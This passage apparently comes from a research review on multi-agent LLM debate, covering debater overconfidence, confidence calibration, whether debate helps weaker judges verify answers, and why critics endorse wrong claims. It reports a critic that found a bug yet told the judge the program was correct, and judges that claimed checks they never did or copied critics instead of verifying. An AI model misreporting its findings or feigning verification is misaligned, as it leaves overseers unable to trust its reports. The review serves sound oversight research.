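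They also estimated how many independent votes the three copies were worth, using

n_eff = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the copies being right on the same question. If their errors are independent, ρ is 0 and n_eff is 3. If they are always right or wrong together, ρ is 1 and n_eff is 1, in line with the general point in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) that perfectly correlated votes carry the weight of one. After twelve rounds of debate, n_eff was between 1.02 and 1.07, against 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that worked alone.

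When n_eff is low, a reader should treat "all three agree" after a debate as roughly one opinion. Three copies convinced by a sound proof would also count as about one vote, so a low n_eff doesn't mean that the debate did harm. In shorter, three-round debates, accuracy was 0.5 to 1.2 points higher than for a vote over the first answers, though the smallest of these gains could be chance.

### Both sides expect to win

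Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, studied stated confidence in two-sided debates. Ten models took part in 60 debates on six policy motions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, the model that gave it privately stated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. At that point it had read its opponent's speeches from earlier rounds, but not from the current one.

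Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves, with and without telling them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%. The table shows average stated chances of winning:

| Opponent | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| A copy | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| A copy, and told that the odds were even | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

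If each debate has two sides and one winner, half of all debaters win, so calibrated estimates of the chance of winning must average 50% across all debaters, however unequal the models are. The average estimate at the close of the debates was 83.3%, about 33 points too high. Even models told that they had a 50% chance of winning became overconfident, mostly after reading the opening speeches.

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended more than 75% confident of winning. If their estimates were calibrated, this could happen in at most a third of debates. More than three in four of the estimates above 75% would have to come from winners, so for every loser who gave one, there would have to be at least three winners who did. A debate in which both sides are above 75% has one such loser and one such winner, so the other two winners must come from two other debates. Prasad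 and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both sides to be above 75%, which is too strong for a single debate. Neither side had read the other's closing speech, and two debaters with different information can each have good reason to expect to win.

These results concern winning an argument rather than whether a claim is true. The motions had no correct answer, and the model judges that Prasad and Nguyen tried were too inconsistent to establish who had won. A model told to argue for one side may also be staying in that role when it states its chances of winning. Similarly, US college debaters in a study that Prasad and Nguyen cite put their chances at 65% on average.

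Asking each model to consider why its opponent might win reduced the rise in confidence from over 10 points to about 3. The models started at 67.0% and ended at 70.1%, so the prompt left their initial overconfidence in place.

A debater's confidence does not necessarily carry over to the judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges' Brier scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy.

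### Confidence in right and wrong answers

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared agents' stated confidence with whether their answers were correct. Groups of typically three, five or seven agents worked on 7,300 tasks in subjects including medicine, finance and programming. On most tasks, the agents first answered separately and stated their confidence. They then read each other's answers, explanations and confidence scores and revised their own, for at most five rounds in all. The table shows average confidence for traces (records of whole debates) that ended in right and wrong answers. The first-round figures are the final figures minus the reported rise.

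| | Right final answer | Wrong final answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 87.6 | 78.9 | 8.7 |
| Final round | 93.1 | 89.3 | 3.8 |
| Rise | 5.5 | 10.5 | |

Debate reduced the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers by more than half. The final confidence figures are therefore less useful than the initial ones for judging whether an answer is right.

Debate closed about half of the gap between initial confidence and the maximum of 100 for both right traces (45% of a 12.4-point gap) and wrong ones (50% of a 21.2-point gap). Confidence in wrong traces rose by more points, but it had more room to rise, so this doesn't show that debate favours confidence in wrong answers. A simple explanation consistent with these results is that discussion pushes every answer towards certainty, whether or not it is right. In the counting model of Choi and colleagues, further rounds similarly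 make an agent's belief harder to change without making it more accurate on average.

Confidence was weakly related to correctness. When an agent changed its answer, its confidence rose by 10.6 points in debates that ended right and 7.4 in those that ended wrong. Right traces also finished with significantly higher confidence than wrong ones, but the gap was only 3.8 points, and wrong traces still ended at 89% on average.

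### Agreeable language and fixed choices

Models can change how much agreement they express without changing their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions from international surveys. For each reply, a model received a friendly instruction (to look for common ground), a hostile one (to test the other position and not agree without a good reason) or no instruction about tone. It then labelled how far it agreed with the message it was answering and gave its current answer to the survey question.

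Depending on the group, models strongly agreed in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and in 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. Yet 92.2% to 96.6% of final choices matched the initial ones. Both can be true because the agreement label was about the other model's message. A model can accept a conclusion but dispute the reasons for it, or concede a point without changing its choice.

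In another test, Qian secretly told one model to oppose the message it was answering. The model that received the objection leaned towards disagreement in 76.0% of replies, up from 25.7% without the intervention, but it changed its choice in only 7.7% of cases, up from 6.4%. A transcript full of objections is therefore poor evidence that a model changed its choice. The questions had no correct answers, so the study provides no evidence about accuracy, and keeping an initial choice wasn't necessarily a mistake.

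### What answer probabilities measure

Qian also looked at the probabilities that two of the models assigned to their choices. When Qwen3.8-27B had seen only the question, it assigned a probability of 45.9% to the option it later chose. Once the discussion contained its own earlier answer, that probability rose to 93.0%. Inkling's rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Later turns changed these probabilities very little, even after objections.

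Qian attributes the jump to the model having stated an answer, which is plausible because a text that defends one option is likely to continue with that option. Part of the jump may also come from the reasoning the models did before stating their answers. Qian turned reasoning off when reading the probabilities, so the first reading did not benefit from it. Under either explanation, the 93% figure does not mean that the option has a 93% chance of being right.

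To find out when a model settles on a new answer, Batra and colleagues checked its answer probabilities after it had read the other copies' messages but before it wrote any reasoning of its own. In 65.4% of the cases where Qwen3.5-9B went on to change its answer in a debate, the new answer was already the most probable one. The figure was 22.3% when it changed its answer without reading any messages from other copies. Much of the reasoning it wrote after reading those messages therefore came too late to have produced the change, so a detailed explanation of why it now agrees shouldn't add much confidence.

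Researchers can also measure probabilities across all the words of an argument. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) did this for both roles in debates about essay scores, where a "Constructor" argued for a range of scores and an "Auditor" looked for weaknesses in that argument. GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, played both roles, and GPT-5-mini rated the quality of the reasoning.

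| | Constructor | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between word probabilities and rated quality | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| AUROC for detecting serious failures | 0.80 | 0.63 |

Word probabilities were thus a better guide to the quality of an argument for a score than to the quality of the criticism. This is a problem for verification, because users most need to know how reliable the critic is. One possible reason for the difference is that a critic can choose among many objections, so the words of even a good objection may have low probabilities.

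These figures are probably too high, because Keramati and colleagues computed many statistics from the probabilities, such as averages over the start or end of a response, and reported the strongest correlation for each kind of rating. The ratings also came from another model, so the study doesn't show whether word probabilities can identify correct essay scores.

### When sharing confidence helps

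*Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025) provides the best evidence for using confidence in debate. In its system, ConfMAD, two models take turns answering and attach a confidence score to each answer. The score is either a number the model states or the average probability of the words in its answer. GPT-4o-mini debated Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4 on four benchmarks.

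Lin and Hooi also tried correcting the scores before sharing them. Their most reliable method, Platt scaling, converts a raw score s into

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(As + B))

where they fit A and B to the models' first answers on separate questions with known answers. If a model says 95% but is usually right 70% of the time when it does, the other model sees something close to 70%. The table shows the average gain over the same debate without confidence scores, across the eight combinations of partner and benchmark:

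| Score shared | Uncorrected | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Word probability | 1.7 points | 3.3 points |
| Stated confidence | 2.4 points | 3.6 points |

Part of the gain could come from how the system picks its final answer. ConfMAD takes the more confident model's answer, while the debate without scores settles disagreements between the two models at random. But when the models' stated confidence was corrected, their own final answers also improved by 3.3 points on average, so the scores did help them during the debate.

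It is still unclear how much debate adds once the scores are available. Lin and Hooi used five methods for comparison, none of which simply takes the more confident of the two first answers. On one benchmark, Phi-4 alone (76.0%) also beat every version of the debate.

In their data, confidence also becomes less useful as a debate goes on. When GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 disagreed on MMLU and one of them was right, the right one was more confident in 66.8% of cases before the debate and 57.5% after one round, based on corrected word probabilities. With uncorrected probabilities, the figure fell from 60.8% to 27.3%, so after one round the more confident model was usually wrong. Some of this fall is expected because the models tend to settle the easier disagreements first. The correction may also no longer fit once the models have read each other's answers, because A and B came from first answers.

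*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes a way to address this. It uses reinforcement learning to train models to state calibrated confidence during the debate and to consider the confidence other models state.

### Using confidence after a debate

A confidence score from the end of a debate can help decide which answers to check first if someone has tested it on answers from the same round of the same kind of debate. Without such a test, a score of 90% shouldn't be read as a 90% chance of being right. The test should also measure how many times more likely a correct answer is to get a high score than an incorrect one (the likelihood ratio), as for a critic's approval.

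Rising confidence is a bad reason to end a debate or conclude that it worked, because confidence also rises when the answer is wrong. Agreement between models that have read each other's answers is unreliable for the same reason.

Agreement is a more useful sign of correctness when the agents reach it before seeing each other's answers. Most of the debates run by Pitre and colleagues ended as soon as the agents agreed. When the agents agreed in the first round, having answered separately, their answer was right about 82% of the time. When the debate went on longer, the final answer was right 46% of the time. Much of the difference is probably because agents agree sooner on easier questions, but early agreement still helps a user decide which answers to check. A debate system should therefore save the first answers and confidence scores and report them alongside the final ones.

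## Does hearing a debate help a weaker judge tell right from wrong?

Debate helps a weaker judge most reliably when the debaters supply facts that the judge lacks. When the judge can already see everything needed to check a claim, debate has improved some judges' verdicts, left others unchanged and made a few worse.

A judge who can't solve a problem may recognise a flaw that someone else points out, because finding a flaw can take a long search while checking it may take one short calculation. Elasky and colleagues give an example from a programming contest. A program receives two numbers, n and s, and must build a tree from n points, with one point as the root and every other point attached below another. A point's subtree is that point and everything below it, and the sizes of all the subtrees must add up to s. If no such tree exists, the program must print "No".

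The proposer's program accepts any target sum s from n up to a maximum. But the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, which comes from attaching every other point directly to the root, so that the root's subtree contains n points and each of the others contains one. For n = 3, the smallest sum is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so when s = 4 the program wrongly prints "Yes" and produces a tree whose sum is 5.

A judge model that saw only the program tried the sample inputs and one trivial case, then approved it. When a critic pointed out the lower limit of 2n − 1, the judge built a test with three points, traced the program through it and rejected the program. The judge still had to run the test, because a false objection can sound as good as a true one, but it didn't have to find the bug itself or write a correct program.

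### When the judge cannot read the source

Early experiments made judges weaker by hiding a text from them. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a long text to write convincing arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. These arguments didn't help people who hadn't read the full text to choose the right answer. The researchers then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but people still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

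Later results were better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, people who judged debates between humans about a text the judges couldn't see were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard a single human consultant. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a consultant, and they rated the AI debaters as worse at responding to their opponents.

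In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debate between AI models clearly improved the judge's accuracy. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a hard question about it. The judge couldn't read the story, but the debaters could quote from it, and a program checked that the quotations were genuine.

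| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A model judge that read the whole story scored 92.5%, so reading the debate was much better than reading nothing but worse than reading the source. Consultants could also quote and had the same total number of words, so debate probably beat consultancy because an opponent can quote the passages a consultant leaves out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that in the earlier human consultancies, many judges went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

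Khan and colleagues also had each debater write several versions of an argument and submit the one that a model rated most persuasive. This made judges less accurate in consultancies but more accurate in debates, where the extra persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one.

### When nothing is hidden

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks, six of which hid nothing from the judge. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5. On the tasks with a hidden article, debate beat answering without the article for every judge except the weakest, and reading the article was better still. On the five text tasks without a hidden article, which covered subjects such as maths, logic and science, the result depended on the judge:

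- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, was more accurate alone than after a debate.
- GPT-3.5 was more accurate after a debate (p = 0.037).
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference.
- Gemini Pro 1.5, judging copies of itself, was more accurate alone.

This pattern suggests that much of the earlier gain came from retrieving evidence rather than from better verification.

Debate may still help a judge catch errors without raising its overall accuracy. When the stronger model could choose which answer to defend, it chose the right one on 84% of questions in the five text tasks. In consultancy, where it had no opponent, judges tended to accept its choice whether it was right or wrong. In debate, judges accepted far fewer of its wrong choices, but also somewhat fewer of its right ones. Overall, the best judge was about as accurate in debate as in consultancy, while the weaker judges were less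 accurate in debate.

### A critic that can agree

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps in the harder case, where the judge sees the whole problem and answer. The proposer writes a solution, and the critic states whether it agrees and why. The two then exchange further arguments before the judge labels the solution right or wrong. The study compares this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic.

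The researchers used 976 programming problems, with hidden tests to determine which solutions were correct, and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require a model to work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. One model acted as both proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same family judged.

| Task | Debater (problems it solves alone) | Judge (problems it solves alone) | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy |
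|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 points, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points, not significant |

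With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points, so the three successful pairings gained between 7 and 16 points. The logic figures are imprecise because they come from few puzzles, and both confidence intervals have a lower bound of about 6 points. Macro-F1 can also favour a judge that divides its verdicts more evenly between approval and rejection. The researchers later calculated balanced accuracy, which doesn't have this problem. It rose by 13 to 14 points for the same three pairings.

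Much of the improvement came from approving fewer wrong answers. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge approved about 95% of right solutions after either procedure, but it approved 61% of wrong ones after consultancy and only 33% after a debate. The likelihood ratio of an approval therefore rose from about 1.6 to 2.9. An approved solution was right 81% of the time after consultancy and 89% of the time after a debate. (These figures follow from the error rates that Elasky and colleagues report.)

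On the logic puzzles, hearing only the proposer's defence helped the judge, Opus 4.5, recognise right answers but also made wrong answers more convincing. With no defence, the judge rejected right answers on 21.0% of puzzles and approved wrong answers on 16.0%. After it read the defence, the rates were 2.5% and 27.7%. With a critic also present, they were 0.8% and 18.5%.

### Was the judge checking or copying?

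Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says.

The error rates fit the first condition. The table shows how often each party mislabelled the proposer's answer, with the critic's rate calculated from its agreements and disagreements:

| Debater / judge | Judge, seeing only the answer | Critic | Judge, after the debate |
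|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 21.7% | 10.7% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 24.2% | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 37.0% | 21.9% | 19.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 16.7% | 20.3% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 25.1% | 23.7% | 22.4% |

Where debate helped, the critic made far fewer errors than the judge did alone. In the other two pairings, the critic was worse than the judge or barely better, so it could do little to help. All five debater models were better at checking answers than at solving problems, so that ability didn't predict where debate would help.

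For the second condition, Claude Opus read transcripts and recorded whether the judge did work of its own, such as tracing the code or building a counterexample. The table shows how often the judge did so when its verdict was correct. Each range covers the versions with and without further arguments after the opening statements.

| Debater / judge | No critic | Critic present |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 94–99% | 97–98% |
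| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% |

In one gpt-oss debate, the critic warned that a program failed when its input was 0, where the correct output is 1. The judge replied with a table of tests, in which it stated that the program had a special case for 0 and printed 1. The program had no such case and would have printed 4, but the judge approved it with a stated confidence of 0.99.

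The evidence for the second condition is weaker than these rates make it look. The same two pairings failed both conditions, so the experiment can't show whether checking matters once the critic is good enough. The gpt-oss judge also did much less visible checking with a critic present, yet its error rate hardly changed. If checking had made it accurate, its error rate should have risen. No person confirmed Claude Opus's labels.

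In the three successful pairings, the judges' error rates were close to the critics' own, as would happen if the judges mostly copied the critics. Further results from the researchers in June 2026 support this explanation. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop is expected because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions. Still, the researchers now think that much of the gain comes from the critic's greater skill and that the judges are probably accepting its verdicts without checking them, even though the prompts told them to verify the solution themselves.

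If so, a user could take the critic's verdict and get nearly the same accuracy without a judge. A judge becomes essential when the critic may be trying to mislead it, but nothing in this experiment gave the critic a reason to do that. Even an honest critic passes its mistakes on to the judge, and here the critic's mistakes mostly came from approving wrong answers.

### Rebuttals, prompts and better judges

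The rounds of argument after the critic's opening brought no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them on 94% to 99% of questions. With the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, the later rounds changed 104 rejections to approvals and 28 approvals to rejections, without improving macro-F1. A full debate between the Gemini models cost about $0.49 per puzzle, compared with $0.13 for the critic's opening and a verdict.

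Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round and three. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates. For a single verdict, one independent critique seems to provide most of the benefit of a longer debate. Later rounds might help more once models are trained to use them.

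The size of the gain depends heavily on how well the judge does without the critic. Elasky and colleagues reran the verdicts on programs from the larger Qwen pairing with a simpler prompt that left out instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and to build an independent test. They also tried a stronger judge, the same 122-billion-parameter model they used for the debaters.

| Judge and prompt | Macro-F1 after consultancy | Macro-F1 after debate | Gain |
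|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original prompt | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| 35B, simpler prompt | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| 122B, original prompt | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| 122B, simpler prompt | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points, not significant |

The simpler prompt raised scores after consultancy but barely changed scores after debate. About half of the original 14-point gain therefore came from the original prompt lowering scores when the judge had no critic. But the simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, partly because the model then returned more verdicts that the software couldn't read.

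Giving the judge more text from the proposer's side was no substitute for a critic. On the code problems, adding a second consultant with its own solution made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pairing and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

### The mathematics results

In June 2026 the researchers added more than 700 maths problems for each of three pairings. The table shows macro-F1:

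| Debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

They count the first two pairings as successes because debate beat consultancy, which brings the total to five of eight. But all three judges did worse after reading the proposer's defence than after seeing only the answer. Against the answer-only baseline, gpt-oss gained nothing from debate and the smaller Qwen pairing lost 5 points. Only the larger Qwen pairing improved on both baselines.

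In the new results, gpt-oss also counts as a success in maths and a failure in code, so the benefit may not depend on the pairing alone. Eight combinations from five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule. Every judge also came from the same family as its critic, so both may miss errors that a judge from another family would catch.

### People judging factual claims

Experiments with people have given more encouraging results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged factual claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued for assigned sides and could cite sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Final accuracy was higher with debate than with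 consultancy by 15.2 points among people with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7 points among sceptics, though the sceptics' difference could be chance.

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose subjects on which people were less likely to have firm opinions, such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers. They wrote pairs of true and false statements and assigned two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 to defend opposite statements in each pair. In a debate about US policy in the 1970s, one debater argued that the country had banned supersonic passenger flights and cited Concorde's commercial service. The other argued that no reliable supersonic aircraft existed to ban. A reader who remembers Concorde can dismiss the second argument, but other readers cannot check it from the transcript.

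The study included 507 people in five experiments. Its headline result, a rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, comes from the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again. Two other groups did the same before a group discussion, and their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, so about 10 points is a better estimate of the gain than 16. Discussing the debate with others afterwards didn't help, as accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

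In both studies, debate did better because fewer people abandoned right answers. The table shows how often people changed their answers, as a share of people in the 92-person debate group and the 80-person consultancy group, and as a share of sessions for people with mainstream beliefs in the COVID-19 study. All the figures follow from results in the two papers.

| Claims and procedure | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
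|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 43% | 13% |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 42% | 36% |
| Science and technology, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Science and technology, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

A lone consultant corrected mistakes about as often as a debate did. But it also persuaded many people to give up right answers, as expected, since it argued for a falsehood half the time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found the same weakness in conversations with a single model. When people were unsure, the models persuaded them of truths and falsehoods equally well. Falsehoods were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth.

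Whether debate beats consultancy therefore depends on how often the consultant is right. In the COVID-19 study, people ended with the right answer in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth and in 37% when it argued for a falsehood. A consultant that was right 80% of the time would therefore leave people right about 75% of the time, compared with 70% after debates. The two procedures would do equally well if the consultant were right about 70% of the time. These estimates assume that a model is as persuasive when it picks its side as when it is assigned one, which may not be true. People would still accept most of an accurate consultant's errors, so they would do better than after debates because they trusted a good source, not because they verified its claims.

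### Model judges on the same debates

Carro and colleagues gave the science and technology debates to model judges as well:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's loss could be due to chance (p = 0.068), but its accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, and that drop was significant.

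In other tests, the researchers prompted the judges to hold a true or false belief about the general subject. Debate then significantly improved GPT-4o's score, by 7 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's, by 10, but not GPT-5.2's. These results are hard to interpret because the prompt told the judge to answer from the assigned point of view but to abandon it for a good enough reason. A change of answer may reflect how a model balances these two instructions rather than how well it weighs evidence.

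The COVID-19 study reported better results for model judges. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, and 78.5% when it played a person with a given background and the debaters knew that background. Debate beat consultancy for every type of judge, but that comparison doesn't show whether debate made the models more accurate than they would have been using only what they already knew.

### Do these studies conflict?

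The studies of Elasky and of Carro both found that debate helped some model judges and not others, but they tested different abilities. In Carro's debates, as in those of Khan and the COVID-19 study, debaters were assigned to argue for both the true and the false statements, so a debater's position was no evidence of the truth and the judge had to work out which argument was better. Elasky's critic could agree with the proposer, so its verdict was evidence in itself, and a judge could improve by copying a good critic without understanding its argument. Elasky's positive results are therefore weak support for the conjecture of Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

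The claims also differ in how a judge can check them. A judge can trace a program or compare a rule with example grids using only what is on the page. But it can't confirm from a transcript that a fusion reactor reached a certain output, so it has to rely on what it remembers or on which account seems more plausible. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. This would explain why debate helped the people in their study, and why it helped Khan's model judges when they couldn't read the story.

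Prior knowledge may explain much of the remaining difference between people and models. After debate, the 92-person group corrected 35% of its wrong answers and abandoned 11% of its right ones. Accuracy rose by 16 points because most of the initial answers were wrong. A judge that started at 85% accuracy and changed its answers at the same rates would gain about 5 points and lose about 9, for a net loss of roughly 4. Claude Sonnet 4 started at about that level and lost 6 points. So the same debate could help a person who is mostly guessing but reduce the accuracy of a model that usually knows the answer, even if both are equally good at judging arguments.

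## How does a critic come to endorse what it was asked to test?

A critic often endorses a wrong claim because it tests the claim against the proposer's assumptions. It may also have read earlier drafts, followed other reviewers, or believed the claim from the start. Sometimes no critic approved the claim, but a later stage of the pipeline treated a missing review or a lost warning as approval.

All five critics tested by Elasky and colleagues approved wrong answers more often than they rejected right ones. The paper reports that 7% to 20% of all answers received an undeserved endorsement, but most of the answers were right. As a share of the wrong answers, the figure is between 22% and 53%:

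| Critic and task | Wrong answers approved | Right answers rejected | Likelihood ratio of an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, logic | 22% | 1% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, code | 27% | 5% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 37% | 16% | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.6, logic | 51% | 3% | 1.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B, code | 53% | 4% | 1.8 |

An approval from either of the last two critics less than doubles the odds that an answer is right. Part of this leniency may come from the prompt, which told the code critics to agree with any reasonable solution. It also warned them that they would lose if they disagreed with a solution the judge found correct, although they would also lose if they missed an error.

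### Testing a claim against its own assumptions

In the coding contest example, the tree-building program accepts target sums as low as n, although the smallest possible sum for a tree with n points is 2n − 1. One of the five inputs the critic traced asked for two points and a sum of 2, which is impossible because the only tree with two points has a sum of 3. The critic wrote "Yes" as the expected output, saw that the program printed "Yes" and recorded a match. It apparently took the expected output from the program's condition instead of working it out from the problem.

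On the last input, the critic reached a step that seemed to add no points, wrote a question about whether the loop would ever end, and left the calculation unfinished. It then listed the program's actual output as "Yes (Logic holds)", which restates the claim it was supposed to test.

The same critic later found the bug. While preparing its speech to the judge, it worked out the limit of 2n − 1 and saw that the program would print "Yes" for the impossible input. But the rules didn't let it change its verdict, and its instructions were to present its position as correct. So it told the judge that the program correctly identifies whether a tree exists. The judge found the bug with a test of its own and marked the critic's assessment as wrong. (In their summary of this debate, Elasky and colleagues credit the critic with raising the lower limit, but in the full transcript it defends the program.)

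To see how common such errors are, the researchers had Claude Opus read critics' transcripts and label their behaviour. In 85% to 100% of the wrong endorsements it reviewed, the critic had accepted the proposer's framing, meaning that it checked the answer against the proposer's rule, way of dividing up the problem or expected output instead of against the problem.

These percentages don't prove that the framing caused the errors. Claude Opus received a different prompt for each kind of verdict, so the prompt revealed which endorsements were wrong. A critic that approves a correct answer will often share the proposer's framing too, because the framing is then correct. No human checked the labels, and the review left out the critic in the weakest code pairing.

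Two maths debates show that a critic can check a calculation without checking the assumptions behind it. In a problem about giving candies to 25 students, the proposer took one phrase to allow any division of the students, added the whole numbers from 0 to 24 and answered 300. The critic correctly confirmed the sum but didn't question this reading of the phrase, and the official answer is different. In the other debate, the critic accepted without proof a claim on which the answer depended, that a certain ratio is greatest for a sequence that falls in equal steps. The final answer was right, so a score based on final answers would still count this as a correct approval.

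*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar case from digital forensics. Models read an examiner's interpretation of file timestamps, which relied on the unsupported premise that Windows 10 doesn't update last-access times by default. Most of the models confirmed the interpretation, even though they had the knowledge to object.

### Reading earlier drafts

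The critic in *ProofCouncil* normally keeps its conversation history so it can check whether each new draft of a proof addresses its earlier points. When it accepts a draft, the system sends the draft to a fresh copy of the critic and treats the problem as solved only if that copy also accepts it. On one of the ten research problems in the FirstProof challenge, the original critic accepted drafts at seven iterations. A fresh copy rejected each one, and human referees judged the final proof incomplete.

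A likely explanation is that a critic with access to the earlier rounds starts to judge whether the author has answered its objections. A draft can answer all of them and still have a gap that the critic never listed.

This evidence comes from only one problem, though, and the seven drafts may well have shared the same gap. The system also calls the fresh critic only after a draft is accepted, so a fresh critic that rejected almost everything would have produced the same record.

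A fresh reading doesn't catch every error either. On another FirstProof problem, the critic accepted a proof that relied on a technical assertion its references didn't support. The researchers then showed the proof to the same model, GPT-5.5-Pro, in a separate test. It partly identified the weak point but didn't recognise how serious it was, and asked only for minor revisions. It called for major revisions after seeing a human solution, and agreed that the central assertion was unproved after seeing the referees' reports.

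In a separate trial on open problems from working mathematicians, 2 of the 21 solutions that received feedback solved an easier problem than the one intended. The same model wrote and critiqued the solutions and interpreted the problem statement the same way in both roles, so the critic was unlikely to catch the error.

### Following other reviewers

A critic that reads other reviewers' verdicts may change its own to match. The change alone doesn't show that it yielded to them, because models also change their answers when asked again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated these two causes. They gave multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o and selected 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then answered again under three conditions, starting from its first answer every time. In the first condition it saw no other answers, in the second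 it saw the other copies' answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning.

With no other answers in view, 37% of the answers changed. Of those that stayed the same, 29% changed to another copy's answer once the model could see what the others had chosen. Some changed only after it had seen the reasoning as well:

| When the copy changed its answer | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
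|---|---|---|---|---|
| When asked again, with no other answers | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Only after seeing the others' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Only after seeing their reasoning too | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

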